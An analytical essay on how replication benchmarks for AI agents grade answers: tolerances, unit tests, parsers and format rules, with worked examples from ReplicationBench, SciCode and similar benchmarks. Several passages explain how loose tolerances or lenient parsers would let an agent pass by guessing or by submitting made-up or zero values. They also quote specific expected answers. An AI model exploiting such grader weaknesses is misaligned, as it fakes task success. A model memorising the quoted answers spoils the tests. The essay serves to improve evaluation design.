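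In a later experiment in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, people reproduced results from 20 papers with or without an agent's help. To allow for rounding, they first rounded their result to the paper's number of decimals and checked whether the two agreed to within about 0.00000000002. If not, they ran the code twice more to allow for randomness and calculated a prediction interval from the three results. Participants were told to check whether "the reproduction value" falls inside this interval, but this presumably should be the paper's value. Any of three values is always within 1.16 sample standard deviations of their mean, and the interval is wider than that, so a reproduced value could never fail.

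An answer can also vary between runs even if the first few agree. One CORE-Bench question asks which line on a plot is highest at a certain point, and the team's three runs all gave the same answer. Later, several agents failed the question without making any visible mistake, so the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. An analysis that gives a different answer one time in five will produce three matching runs about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

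Extra runs on the same computer would not have revealed the difference between Python 3.6 and 3.12, because repeated runs in one software environment measure only the variation within that environment. Differences between environments matter most at CORE-Bench's hardest level, where agents have to build the environment themselves, but the interval doesn't account for them. A better estimate would include runs with several plausible sets of software versions, though a large disagreement between them might be a reason to drop the question instead of widening its margin.

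### Tolerances based on judgement

ReplicationBench gives every task a fixed tolerance. The astrophysicists who helped write the tasks can allow for variation that repeated runs of one script would not reveal, such as reasonable differences in method. In one task, the agent groups neighbouring pixels in an image of a galaxy to get a clearer signal. The expected answer is 337 pixels in 96 groups, give or take 50 pixels and 10 groups. The task needs some margin because the instructions let agents decide how to crop the image.

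Experts can also set tolerances that suit results near zero. In a task from the same paper, on how much dust reddens a galaxy's light, one expected value is −0.04 with a tolerance of 0.05. A relative tolerance of 10% would have allowed an error of only 0.004.

The next example is harder to defend. The agent has to estimate the electron density of two components of the galaxy's gas, which it separates by the width of their spectral lines. For each component, it reports a median and a measure of spread, in electrons per cubic centimetre.

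| Component | Quantity | Expected | Tolerance | Accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Median | 300 | 50 | 250 to 350 |
| Narrow | Spread | 100 | 50 | 50 to 150 |
| Broad | Median | 40 | 50 | −10 to 90 |
| Broad | Spread | 20 | 50 | −30 to 70 |

All four values have a tolerance of 50, which is 17% of the largest and 250% of the smallest. Zero and negative densities would both pass for the broad component, even though a density cannot be negative and zero would mean there were no free electrons to measure. An agent that fitted only one component, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in one run, could submit zeros for the other without failing the task. The two narrow values still test the agent's work, but the task hardly tests the second half of the analysis.

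Setting the tolerance on a logarithmic scale keeps zero and negative values out of the accepted range for the quantity itself. Another task from this paper gives the density of gas flowing out of the galaxy as a base-10 logarithm of 1.7 ± 0.5. That corresponds to about 50 electrons per cubic centimetre, with an accepted range of 16 to 158. An absolute tolerance on a logarithm works like a relative tolerance on the quantity.

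The width of a tolerance on a logarithm is also easy to underestimate. The task's reference answer for the base-10 logarithm of the gas's mass, in units of the Sun's mass, is 8.28 ± 1.5. Because 10^1.5 is about 32, the mass can be 32 times too large or too small and still pass, even though 1.5 is only 18% of 8.28. The accepted range is about 6 million to 6 billion solar masses.

The task's other values make this less lenient than it looks, at least for an agent that does the calculation. The agent also reports the gas's speed, the distance it has travelled and the rate at which mass flows out. The expected values fit a simple relation:

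outflow rate = mass × speed / distance

The logarithm of the rate has a tolerance of only 0.5, so the rate can be off by a factor of about 3. The speed must be within 200 km/s of 700 km/s, and the distance within 2 kiloparsecs of 5 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). If an agent's numbers obey the relation and its rate, speed and distance are within tolerance, its answer for the mass can be wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 at most. An agent that makes up its numbers doesn't have to obey the relation, so its answer for the mass can be wrong by a factor of up to 32 and still pass.

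Judgement can also produce tolerances that are too narrow. Two ReplicationBench tasks test Abacus, a program that simulates how matter clusters under gravity. In both, the agent must place 65,536 particles at random in a box, calculate the force on each with the same main settings, and report the median error compared with a more precise method. The expected answers are 0.000012 and 0.000011, each with a tolerance of 0.000001, so they differ by the full tolerance.

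An agent could reasonably do the calculation once and submit the result to both tasks, but it would pass both only with a value between 0.000011 and 0.000012. A median over so many particles should barely change from one random arrangement to another, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap between the expected values. The gap might arise because one task specifies single-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers to about seven digits, while the other doesn't mention precision. The two margins are no wider than the difference between two published answers to nearly the same question.

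### Scientific uncertainty and guessing

Astrophysicists often know an outflow's mass only roughly, so a wide tolerance is easy to justify. If a tenfold change in a published estimate wouldn't surprise experts, failing an agent for being 20% off seems pedantic. Papers also leave out details that anyone re-implementing the analysis has to fill in. One of the social-science papers that Kohler and colleagues used didn't specify which kind of F-statistic (a test of a model's explanatory strength) it reported. One agent used its software's default and another worked out the intended version, and their tables received different grades.

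The uncertainty in a scientific result is usually larger than the variation between correct replications of it. An outflow's mass, for example, is uncertain partly because of assumptions about the gas and the limits of the telescope. Two people who apply the same method to the same data share nearly all of these problems, so their answers should be much closer to each other than to the true value. The tolerance should therefore depend on how far apart two competent replications would be. Ye and colleagues could have measured this by asking a second astrophysicist to do some of the tasks, though it would be hard to find volunteers for tasks that take days.

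Wide margins also let an agent pass by guessing. Suppose an agent knows only that outflows of this kind contain between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ solar masses, a range chosen here for illustration. If it picks a logarithm between 6 and 10 at random, it has a 75% chance of being within 1.5 of 8.28. If it picks the middle of the range, 8, it passes. Masking the published result doesn't prevent this, because the agent needs only general knowledge of the field.

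A simple model gives a rough idea of how wide the tolerance should be. Suppose correct replications vary around the ground truth with standard deviation σ, and guesses are spread evenly over a range 20σ wide that contains the whole accepted region.

| Tolerance | Correct replications that pass | Guesses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 38% | 5% |
| 1σ | 68% | 10% |
| 2σ | 95% | 20% |
| 3σ | 99.7% | 30% |
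| 5σ | over 99.99% | 50% |

Widening the tolerance to about 2σ prevents many correct answers from being rejected. Beyond 3σ, almost no correct answers are left to gain, but the share of guesses that pass keeps rising at the same rate. The numbers in the last column depend on the assumed range. A task that requires several unrelated values is much harder to guess. With three such values, a tolerance of 3σ would accept only 2.7% of guesses (0.3³).

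Benchmark builders rarely know σ. CORE-Bench estimates it from three runs, which typically makes its interval about twice as wide as it would be if σ were known.

### Sign, size or significance?

Under a single cut-off, a near miss counts the same as a wild error. In their April 2026 study of social-science papers, Kohler and colleagues instead graded each number from A to F. The 48 papers contain 222 usable tables with 14,214 filled cells, and 5,149 of these are regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one thing is associated with another.

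The grade depends on the size of the error and on whether the sign is right. Percentage errors are unstable when the original value is near zero, so the team used absolute differences for original values with magnitudes below 0.001.

| Grade | Most values | Original value below 0.001 in size |
|---|---|---|
| A | less than 2% off | less than 0.002 off |
| B | less than 20% off | less than 0.02 off |
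| C | less than 40% off | less than 0.05 off |
| D | less than 60% off | less than 0.1 off |
| E | 60% off or more, or wrong sign | 0.1 off or more, or wrong sign |
| F | missing | missing |

Before grading, the program rounds each reproduced number to as many digits as the paper reports. It may also rescale a number that seems off by a power of ten, because a paper may report dollars while its dataset uses cents. Rescaling keeps a correct answer from failing over a difference in units, but it also lets an agent's real unit errors go unpenalized.

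Statistical significance doesn't affect the grade, although the team recorded the significance stars from the original tables. For coefficients, the team also reported a separate measure, the difference between the original and reproduced values divided by the original standard error. If the result is below 1.96, the new coefficient lies within the original 95% confidence interval.

The two measures can disagree badly, as four invented coefficients show.

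| Original | Standard error | Reproduced | Difference in standard errors | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.2 | B |
| 2.00 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 10 | B |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.4 | E |
| 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0020 | 15 | A |

The first coefficient is twice its standard error, so it is only just significant at the 5% level. The reproduced value would not be significant with the same standard error, but the change is trivial and a B seems fair. The second is only 5% off, but that is a large discrepancy for such a precise estimate. In the third, neither value is distinguishable from zero, so the change of sign means very little, but it lowers the grade to E. The last reproduced value is four times the original and still gets an A because of the rule for small numbers. That rule suits p-values, where 0.0005 and 0.0020 usually lead to the same conclusion, better than coefficients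 measured in small units.

Standard errors describe how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, but the agents used the original data. A correct re-implementation should therefore land much closer to the published value than 1.96 standard errors. With that tolerance, any answer from 0.002 to 0.198 would match the first coefficient in the table, even though the low end is almost no effect and the high end is nearly twice the published one.

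The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode scaffold, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced. Just over 80% were within the original confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. The sign is a weak test by itself, because an agent that always guessed "positive" would be right 68% of the time.

These figures exclude missing coefficients, and the averages used for table grades exclude cells graded F. If every missing coefficient counts as a failure, OpenCode drops from 91% to 74%, behind Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at 75%.

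Kohler and colleagues also ran two of the agents three times each on 20 of the papers. More than 80% of tables stayed within one letter grade across the three runs. Individual coefficients were much less stable. In about half of the comparisons between two runs of the same agent, the estimates of a coefficient differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. Much of this variation probably arises because the agent makes different choices each time, such as which observations to exclude, so a tolerance wide enough to allow for it would also accept many analyses that depart from the paper.

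## How do unit tests grade scientific code?

A grader runs the agent's function on test inputs and checks the outputs, often with NumPy's `allclose` rule. The grade depends heavily on the choice of inputs, and also on whether the comparison accepts every correct form of the answer.

### From function header to pass or fail

Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SciCode*, asked scientists to turn scripts from their own research into coding problems. The benchmark has 80 main problems from 16 fields, including optics, quantum chemistry and ecology. Each splits into smaller subproblems, 338 in total, and each subproblem requires one Python function. A subproblem works as follows:

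1. A scientist writes a function header, which fixes the function's name and arguments, and a docstring, a note describing its inputs and outputs.
2. The scientist writes a reference implementation, the version of the function that sets the standard.
3. The scientist chooses test inputs and runs the reference implementation on them. The benchmark stores the results as the expected outputs.
4. The model receives the header, the docstring, a description of the step and the code for earlier steps, but no tests. It writes the function.
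5. The grader calls the function on the test inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. The comparison is an assertion, a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition is false.
6. The function passes if every assertion holds. One wrong value or a crash is enough to fail it.

The model has no tools for running its code, so SciCode tests language models rather than agents.

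One of the problems covers the weighted Jacobi method, which solves a set of linear equations by repeatedly improving a guess. The new value of the *i*th unknown is

new *x*ᵢ = (1 − ω)*x*ᵢ + ω(*b*ᵢ − Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)/*a*ᵢᵢ

where the sum covers all the other unknowns, *a* stands for the coefficients, *b* for the right-hand sides, and ω controls how far each step moves from the old guess.

In a simplified version of this task, the function takes the equations, a guess and ω, and returns the next guess. Suppose the equations are 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4 and *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ = 8. With a guess of (1, 1) and ω = 1, the function should return (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and (8 − 1)/4 = 1.75. The table shows three possible tests and the results from two faulty functions. One omits the term (1 − ω)*x*ᵢ, and the other calculates *x*₂ using the new *x*₁ instead of the old one.

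| ω | Guess | Correct output | Term omitted | New *x*₁ used too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.75) | (1.5, 1.75): pass | (1.5, 1.625): fail |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1): pass | (1, 0.875): fail |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1.25, 1.375) | (0.75, 0.875): fail | (1.25, 1.344): fail |

Only the last test detects the missing term, because the term is zero when ω is 1 or the guess is zero. This mistake is easy to make. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that SciCode's own description of the method had omitted the same term.

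### What the test inputs cover

Software engineers often measure test coverage as the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Each of the three Jacobi tests has full coverage by this measure because the function is a single formula, but two of them don't detect a missing term. For scientific code, it is more useful to check which plausible mistakes would change the output on at least one test input.

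A SciCode test of the Lanczos method had this kind of problem. The method builds a series of mutually perpendicular vectors from a matrix and a starting vector. In the test, the matrix was symmetric under reflection and the starting vector read the same forwards and backwards. Every vector in the series had to share that symmetry, so at most four could be independent, but the test called for six. The calculation broke down before reaching the later steps, and a flawed function could pass. Hu and colleagues fixed the test by choosing an asymmetric starting vector.

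To find weak tests in SciCode, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 attempt each problem after scientists had checked it. They then examined the errors and rewrote the numerical tests where necessary to stop wrong code from passing. This check covers only the mistakes GPT-4 made, and later models may make different ones.

They also added tests that rely on scientific knowledge. One checks whether a simulation of the two-dimensional Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, has its phase transition at a temperature of about 2.269 in the model's units, a value known from an exact solution. Unlike a comparison with the reference implementation's output, a test like this can expose a mistake in the reference implementation itself, though it may miss errors that barely move the transition.

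Software versions can also affect whether code passes. Hu and colleagues run each submitted function in two environments, with libraries from 2024 and 2025, and accept a pass in either. For the four models they examined, this changed seven to nine of 287 subproblems from fail to pass. Most of these belonged to one problem whose shared code imports a plotting library that the older environment lacks, so even a correct function would have crashed there.

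Stored outputs can also go out of date. When Hu and colleagues reran unchanged reference code in a modern environment, the expected outputs for five subproblems changed. On four of them, all four models went from failing to passing. A grader could avoid this by running the reference implementation alongside each submission, though that would take longer and wouldn't help if the reference were wrong.

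### When several answers are correct

An element-by-element comparison works only when there is one correct array. Many scientific calculations have several, so their tests need a custom grading function that checks for properties that all correct answers share.

In one SciCode subproblem, the function calculates the shape of an electron's wavefunction, starting from a small value that the programmer can choose freely. Doubling this value doubles every number in the output without changing the shape. The original test accepted only the output from one starting value. Hu and colleagues changed the grader to divide each array by the square root of the sum of its squared entries before comparing. The arrays (1, 2, 2) and (10, 20, 20) then both become (1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

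An answer with every sign reversed would still fail this test, even though it describes the same physical state. To accept both signs, the grader could multiply the two rescaled arrays element by element, add up the products and check that the total is close to 1 or −1.

Signs are also ambiguous in QR decomposition, which writes a matrix *A* as the product of two matrices, *Q* and *R*. The columns of *Q* are perpendicular and have length 1, and *R* has only zeros below its diagonal. For a square matrix, reversing the signs of *Q*'s last column and *R*'s last diagonal entry leaves the product unchanged. The SciCode test accepted only one of the two versions and the task description didn't specify which, so Hu and colleagues added the sign convention to the description.

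A custom grader could instead accept both versions by checking three properties:

- *QR* equals *A*;
- *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix, so *Q*'s columns are perpendicular and have length 1;
- *R* has only zeros below its diagonal.

The test needs all three checks. Without the one on *Q*'s columns, a function could pass by returning *A* itself as *Q* and the identity matrix as *R*.

Specifying a convention is simpler, and may be necessary if later functions depend on it. But checking properties often seems fairer for replication tasks, because papers rarely mention choices that don't affect their results. An agent couldn't know which sign the test's author preferred.

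Code that uses random numbers needs a different solution. One SciCode problem asks for a diffusion Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random moves to estimate an atom's energy. The original test depended on one particular sequence of random numbers, so correct code that drew its numbers in another order would fail. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a check that the mean energy is within 0.05 hartree (a unit of energy used for atoms) of helium's known lowest energy. The new test accepts any valid sequence, but it would also pass a function that returned the textbook value without simulating anything.

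The same approach works for fitted models and orderings. Suppose a function fits two overlapping curves to a spectral line, one narrow and one broad. It could return either curve first, so the grader should sort them by width before comparing. If different parameter values produce almost the same fit, the grader can instead compare the fitted curves at a set of wavelengths. That would be wrong if the paper's conclusion depends on the parameter values.

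### SciCode scores in 2024 and 2026

Tian and colleagues count a main problem as solved only if all its functions and the combined solution are correct. When they released the benchmark in 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26% of the subproblems but only three of the 65 main problems in the test set (4.6%). In that set-up, models had to build on their own earlier functions and received no scientific background. With background text written by the scientists, the model solved eight (12.3%).

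Hu and colleagues tested twelve newer models on both the original benchmark and a corrected version in June and July 2026, giving them the background text. They left out one problem that had no verifiable answer. The table shows how many problems eight of the models solved.

| Model | Main problems (of 64), original | Main problems, corrected | Subproblems (of 287), original | Subproblems, corrected |
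|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 59 | 167 | 282 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 58 | 160 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 | 56 | 165 | 279 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 52 | 170 | 257 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 17 | 51 | 149 | 258 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 50 | 152 | 265 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 49 | 173 | 256 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10 | 45 | 144 | 242 |

Across all twelve models, the share of subproblems solved rose from 45–60% to 84–98%, and the share of main problems solved rose from 9–27% to 69–92%. The gains were large because faulty tests and incomplete descriptions had caused correct code to fail. The best models had nearly solved the set, although the original scores made them look far from mastering it.

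Main-problem scores are still sensitive to single errors. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed only five of 287 subproblems, but each was in a different main problem, so it also failed five of the 64 main problems. Claude Fable 5 failed more subproblems than Claude Opus 4.8 (30 against 22) but fewer main problems (12 against 14), because more of its failures fell within the same main problems. Nearly all the scores come from single runs, so a gap of two main problems is weak evidence of which model is better.

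Leaving out the background text makes the corrected benchmark much harder. GPT-5.5 solves 82.6% of subproblems without it, down from 95.1%, and 65.6% of main problems, down from 90.6%. Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three leading models failed only when they had no background. Some failures were small slips, such as halving a time step twice. In one problem, the description specified a non-standard version of an equation, but all three models used the textbook version.

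Substituting a textbook method is a serious mistake in replication, because the aim is to follow a particular study's method. ReplicationBench (Ye et al.) describes a similar case in which OpenAI's o3 had to compare models of increasing complexity. The paper being replicated printed the formula for the comparison, but o3 used a different one. Its results had roughly the right pattern, but the peak was in the wrong place. A unit test of the function that computed the comparison would have traced the wrong numbers to the formula.

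SciCode provides less evidence about replication. Its problems come from research, but the model doesn't have to read a paper or analyse the study's data.

### Removing functions from published code

Other benchmarks keep a study's code and remove part of it. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) has 100 tasks from 36 papers on natural language processing, all published in 2024. For each task, the model receives the paper's description of an algorithm, a function signature, related literature and the rest of the study's code. It must write the missing function or class method, and the grader runs it on ten test cases in an environment built for that task. ResearchCodeBench applies the same idea to recent machine-learning papers and runs tests on the code a model writes to fill the gaps.

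Ten test cases can catch many mistakes if they differ enough. A mistake that affects 20% of possible inputs has an 80% chance of passing one random test, but only an 11% chance of passing ten independent ones (0.8¹⁰). Ten similar inputs may be little better than one, as with Jacobi tests that all set ω to 1.

These tasks are closer to replication than SciCode is, because the new function has to work in a real repository with data structures and helper functions that other people wrote. But the surrounding code can reveal what the missing function should do, so a model may pass without relying much on the paper.

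In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) built AutoExperiment from the code of four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated. They selected 85 functions, averaging 26 lines, and replaced the contents of each with an error message. The agent receives the incomplete code, a command that runs the experiments, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiments and submit the resulting numbers.

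AutoExperiment sets a coding task but grades it numerically. The grader compares the submitted numbers with those from the original code, and the agent passes only if every result is within 5%. A task with one missing function has about six such results on average. Because the grader doesn't test the functions directly, a mistake in a function matters only if it changes a result by more than 5%.

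When Kim and colleagues made the tasks harder by removing more functions at once, scores fell sharply. The last column below shows the scores that would result if an agent succeeded on each function as often as in the one-function tasks, and independently of the other.

| Model | One function removed | Two removed | Two removed, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
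| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions removed, most models passed almost nothing. Kim and colleagues take the drop in scores as a sign that the benchmark becomes much harder as it approaches replication from scratch. The task as a whole does get harder, but most of the drop from one function to two is what one would expect when an agent has to get both right. The remaining gap could be chance for the three stronger models, because the two-function scores come from 94 tasks. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a 36.5% chance on each function would get five right less than 1% of the time. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably start from a much higher score.

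The paper also mattered more as more functions were removed. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task out of 85. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often work out a missing function from the code around it. Without the paper, performance fell faster as more functions were removed, and GPT-4o failed completely with four missing. A benchmark that removes only one function may therefore be a poor test of whether an agent can turn a paper's description into code.

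Agents in AutoExperiment can run the experiments before submitting, which helps them a great deal. Their first attempts crashed 69% of the time. In one example, GPT-4o wrote a missing function that failed because its data was split between the graphics card and ordinary memory. It read the error message, moved the data and ran the experiments again. When GPT-4o had to follow a fixed sequence of steps and couldn't debug freely, it passed only 8.3% of tasks.

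An agent can find crashes by running the code, but it may miss a function that returns slightly wrong values, because the agent doesn't know the correct ones.

Testing a function by running a whole experiment is also slow. Kim and colleagues shortened some experiments, for example by training a model for fewer steps. In a check on 92 runs, about 96% of the submissions that passed the short experiments also passed the full ones. Unit tests are usually much faster because they can call a function on a few small inputs without training anything.

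### An error that only the unit test detects

A ReplicationBench task on dust in a galaxy shows how a numeric grader can miss a mistake in a function. Dust absorbs blue light more than red, so it changes the ratio between two of hydrogen's spectral lines, H-alpha (red) and H-beta (blue). The agent has to estimate the dust reddening from this ratio in each group of pixels. In the run that Ye and colleagues describe, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet mixed up two components of a galaxy's gas, the agent used the formula

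reddening = 2.33 × log₁₀(ratio/2.85)

A ratio of 2.85 means no dust, and a higher ratio means more. Measurement noise can push the ratio below 2.85, which makes the calculated reddening negative. The agent's function replaced all negative results with zero, with a comment that reddening cannot be negative.

Noise can make an estimate of dust negative even though the real amount can't be. It pushes some estimates up and others down, so removing only the negative ones makes the galaxy look dustier on average than it is. The task's expected answer includes a negative value, so the original analysis must have kept negative estimates.

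A unit test could detect the change with a single input, although ReplicationBench has no such test. For a ratio of 2.6, the formula gives 2.33 × log₁₀(2.6/2.85) = −0.093, but the agent's function returns 0, which fails any reasonable tolerance. The choice of input matters here too, because with a ratio of 3.5 both versions return 0.208 and the test passes.

The numeric task looks only at the distribution of the results. It requires the 16th, 50th and 84th percentiles for each of the gas's two components, narrow and broad. Replacing negative values with zero doesn't change the order of the others, so it affects only percentiles that were negative to begin with. For the narrow component, an agent that did everything else correctly would get these results:

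| Percentile | Expected | With negatives set to zero | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | −0.04 | 0 | 0.05 | pass |
| 50th | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.1 | pass |
| 84th | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1 | pass |

The broad component has the same expected 16th percentile and the same tolerances, so this agent would pass the whole task. Yet its function would have altered at least 16% of the estimates, or about 15 of the 96 groups of pixels in the reference analysis.

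In the actual run, the agent fitted only one component, so it had no broad values to report. The numeric check would catch that omission but not the change to negative values.

### When every function passes but the analysis is wrong

The opposite case occurred in the last task of the same run, where the agent had to estimate how much gas is flowing out of the galaxy, using only the broad component. Its code took the brightness, distance and speed from the broad component, but it took the gas density and dust correction from single-component fits, which the agent had labelled "narrow".

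Suppose each function in this analysis has its own unit test. The density function returns the right density for a given pair of spectral lines, and the mass function returns the right mass for a given brightness, density and distance. Every test passes because each one supplies its own inputs. The mistake is in the line that passes the narrow density to the mass function, and no unit test runs that line.

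The numeric task can catch it because the estimated mass is inversely proportional to the density. The expected density for the outflow is about 50 electrons per cubic centimetre, while the expected median for the narrow component is 300. Using 300 would make the mass six times too small and lower its base-10 logarithm by 0.78. The outflow rate and the wind's power are proportional to the mass, so they would fall by the same factor. The table ignores the smaller effect of the dust correction.

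| Quantity (base-10 logarithm) | Expected | With the narrow density | Tolerance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.70 | 2.48 | 0.5 | fail |
| Mass | 8.28 | 7.50 | 1.5 | pass |
| Outflow rate | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.5 | fail |
| Power | 42.64 | 41.86 | 1 | pass |

Two of the values fail, so the agent fails the task. If the task had required only the mass and the power, the error would have gone unnoticed.

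Tests can also cover the connections between functions, and these are called integration tests. The grader would run the agent's whole program on a small invented galaxy whose narrow and broad components have very different densities, and check the final mass. Using the wrong density would give an obviously wrong answer, even with a fairly wide tolerance. SciCode's requirement that the combined solution be correct serves a similar purpose. Such a test is harder to set up for a full replication, because the agent's program has to accept the invented data in place of the real file and return its results in a form the grader can read.

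## How much of the score depends on the output format?

If an agent finds the right number but stores it under the wrong name, most automatic graders mark the answer wrong. The score then measures both how well the agent did the analysis and how well it followed the formatting instructions.

### What each method requires

In ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues require answers as a JSON dictionary, which pairs keys (names) with values. A submission for the star count might look like this:

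`{"gaia_rv_sample_size": 864268}`

The answer needs valid brackets and quotation marks, a key that matches the grader's, and a numeric value. If a task asks for several values, they must also be in the right order and units. The agent must not round, because the grader compares full-precision values. In their guide for task contributors, Ye and colleagues require instructions to specify the exact output format.

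An agent that follows its instructions can produce invalid JSON. Agents are told to return "None" for any result they cannot compute, but "None" is Python's empty value, and JSON uses "null". A strict JSON parser would reject the whole submission, including any correct answers. An agent that saves its results with Python's JSON library avoids the problem because the library converts "None" to "null". An agent that types the dictionary by hand could still have its submission rejected, unless the grader accepts both.

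For a code task, the agent has to get the file name, function name, arguments and return type right, and use only libraries that the grader has installed. The return type is easy to get wrong. Suppose the star-selection function from the earlier example should return the qualifying rows, and a test checks that it returns one row for table C. Programmers often mark each row true or false instead. For table C, that would give the list (true, false), which picks out the right star but has two entries, so the test fails.

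Array shapes cause similar trouble. NumPy's `allclose` stretches arrays of different shapes to fit each other. If the expected output is the row (1, 2, 3) and the function returns the same numbers as a column, NumPy compares every number with all three and the test fails. Stretching can also produce a false pass, since a function that returns a single 0 matches an expected array of 1,000 zeros. Checking the shape first prevents both problems.

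An agent can catch some of these code errors by calling its function, but a misnamed key in a JSON file causes no crash, so the agent gets no warning.

### Unclear instructions

Strict grading is fair only if the instructions specify the format, and several ReplicationBench tasks fall short of this.

| Task | Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate dust reddening | Use the key `'E(B-V)'_broad`, with a misplaced quotation mark | The key is `E(B-V)_broad` |
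| Classify variable stars from three kinds of data | Report "the average accuracy" | 94.153, a percentage |
| Compare two classifiers on one type of star | "Output both accuracy values" | A dictionary with the keys `photometry_only_rot_accuracy` and `all_modalities_rot_accuracy` |
| Calculate a calibrator's temperature | Output "an array of 2001 floats" (decimal numbers), then "a single float" | 298.0 |
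| Measure a galaxy's outflow | Report a speed with no stated unit and four logarithms with no stated base | Kilometres per second and base 10 |

Some of these are easy to resolve. The other key in the dust task shows the intended pattern, and an astrophysicist would assume base 10. Other tasks from the variable-star paper ask for percentages, so an agent that sees them all can infer the convention. An agent may not see those other tasks in the Harbor edition, where each task has its own run command.

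The two long keys are a bigger problem, because nobody could guess them from the instruction. Ye and colleagues write that agents "fill in a pre-specified data structure", so agents may have received a template containing the keys. The agent prompt in the paper doesn't include a template.

A template might still leave the order of a list unclear. In the task on black-hole masses, the expected answer for the first peak is 9.9, 10.57, 9.42 (median, upper bound, lower bound). The printed instruction is to give the median and a 90% interval, with the 5th percentile listed before the 95th. An agent that followed that order would be off by 5.5 solar masses on both bounds of the second peak.

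This may not have affected any agent. According to the paper's caption, the team edited some instructions for brevity, and the printed version of this one doesn't describe an output format, so the full version may well have given the order. Another ReplicationBench task makes the order clear with an example, in which the list 100, 200, 300 means a 16th percentile of 100, a median of 200 and an 84th percentile of 300.

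### What can a parser repair?

The parser, the part of the grader that reads the submission, can be written to fix small format errors before comparing the answer with the ground truth. A repair is safe if the submission has only one reasonable meaning and the parser can find it without looking at the ground truth. If the parser tries several readings until one matches, it gives the agent extra guesses. Three unrelated values have six possible orders, so accepting any order can make a lucky guess up to six times as likely.

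| Problem | Example | Possible repair | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra text | A sentence before the JSON | Extract the JSON | The text may contain two different answers |
| Number stored as text | "864,268" | Remove the quotation marks and comma | Some countries use a comma as the decimal point |
| Slightly different key | `E(B-V)'_broad` | Ignore punctuation and capitals | Two keys may become identical |
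| Different order | Lower bound before upper bound | Sort the values | Sorting can hide a real mix-up |
| Fraction instead of percentage | 0.94153 for 94.153 | Multiply accuracies below 1 by 100 | The agent may have meant less than 1% |
| Different unit | 700,000 m/s for 700 km/s | Convert if the agent states its unit | Guessing the unit can hide a real error |
| Rounded value | 0.88 for 0.8784 | None | The missing digits are gone |

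Sorting is safe for the black-hole peaks because a median always lies between its bounds. Sorting would be a mistake in a ReplicationBench task on calibrating a radio receiver, where the answer is two parameters, 298 and 1,200, because an agent whose code confused the two would pass.

Converting the expected answer from a percentage to a fraction can introduce a new error if the tolerance isn't converted too. The variable-star task expects 94.153%, with a tolerance of 0.6 percentage points. If the parser changed the expected answer to 0.94153 but left the tolerance at 0.6, the grader would accept any accuracy from about 34% to 100%. Converting the agent's answer to a percentage instead avoids this.

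Unit conversion can also be part of the science. In one task on the Abacus simulation code, the agent has to express a force error as a fraction of the spacing between particles, and is told that its raw result may need converting. A parser that made the conversion would do some of the agent's work. The power-of-ten rescaling that Kohler and colleagues use carries a similar risk.

Rounding is harder to excuse, since the instructions tell agents not to round. The expected value of 0.8784 in the table comes from a task with a tolerance of 0.001, so an answer of 0.88 narrowly fails, which seems reasonable.

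Benchmark builders can avoid some repairs by matching the grader to the kind of answer. *OmicsBench* (2026), a bioinformatics benchmark, has separate graders for tables whose rows can come in any order, lists with a fixed order, and distributions whose keys must match exactly. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on spatial biology data, uses the same answer-extraction component for all its graders, so one fix to it covers every type of task.

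### The cost of a missing or malformed submission

In ResearchBench, Ye and colleagues gave a malformed submission zero for the whole paper, the same score as a missing one. An agent with ten correct results could therefore score zero because of a missing bracket.

If formatting errors are equally likely in good and bad submissions, they lower the average score proportionally. If 10% of submissions are malformed, an agent that would otherwise score 22% would score 19.8%. This loss of about two points is similar to the uncertainty in ReplicationBench's averages.

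Ye and colleagues don't report how many submissions were malformed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 32% failure rate came from token and time limits, so a better parser would not have helped. But if agents saved results as they worked, a benchmark could grade the last saved version when time ran out.

Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a 2026 collection of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, provides more recent evidence on invalid JSON. One of its scaffolds requires the model to write every action as JSON. Open-weight models produced invalid JSON in 7.3% of their runs, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus almost never did. Each error used up one of the agent's steps but did not end the run.

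Leading models therefore seem to have little trouble writing valid JSON, but they can still get the structure wrong. In 2026, for example, renamed columns hurt Claude Opus 5 in BixBench3.

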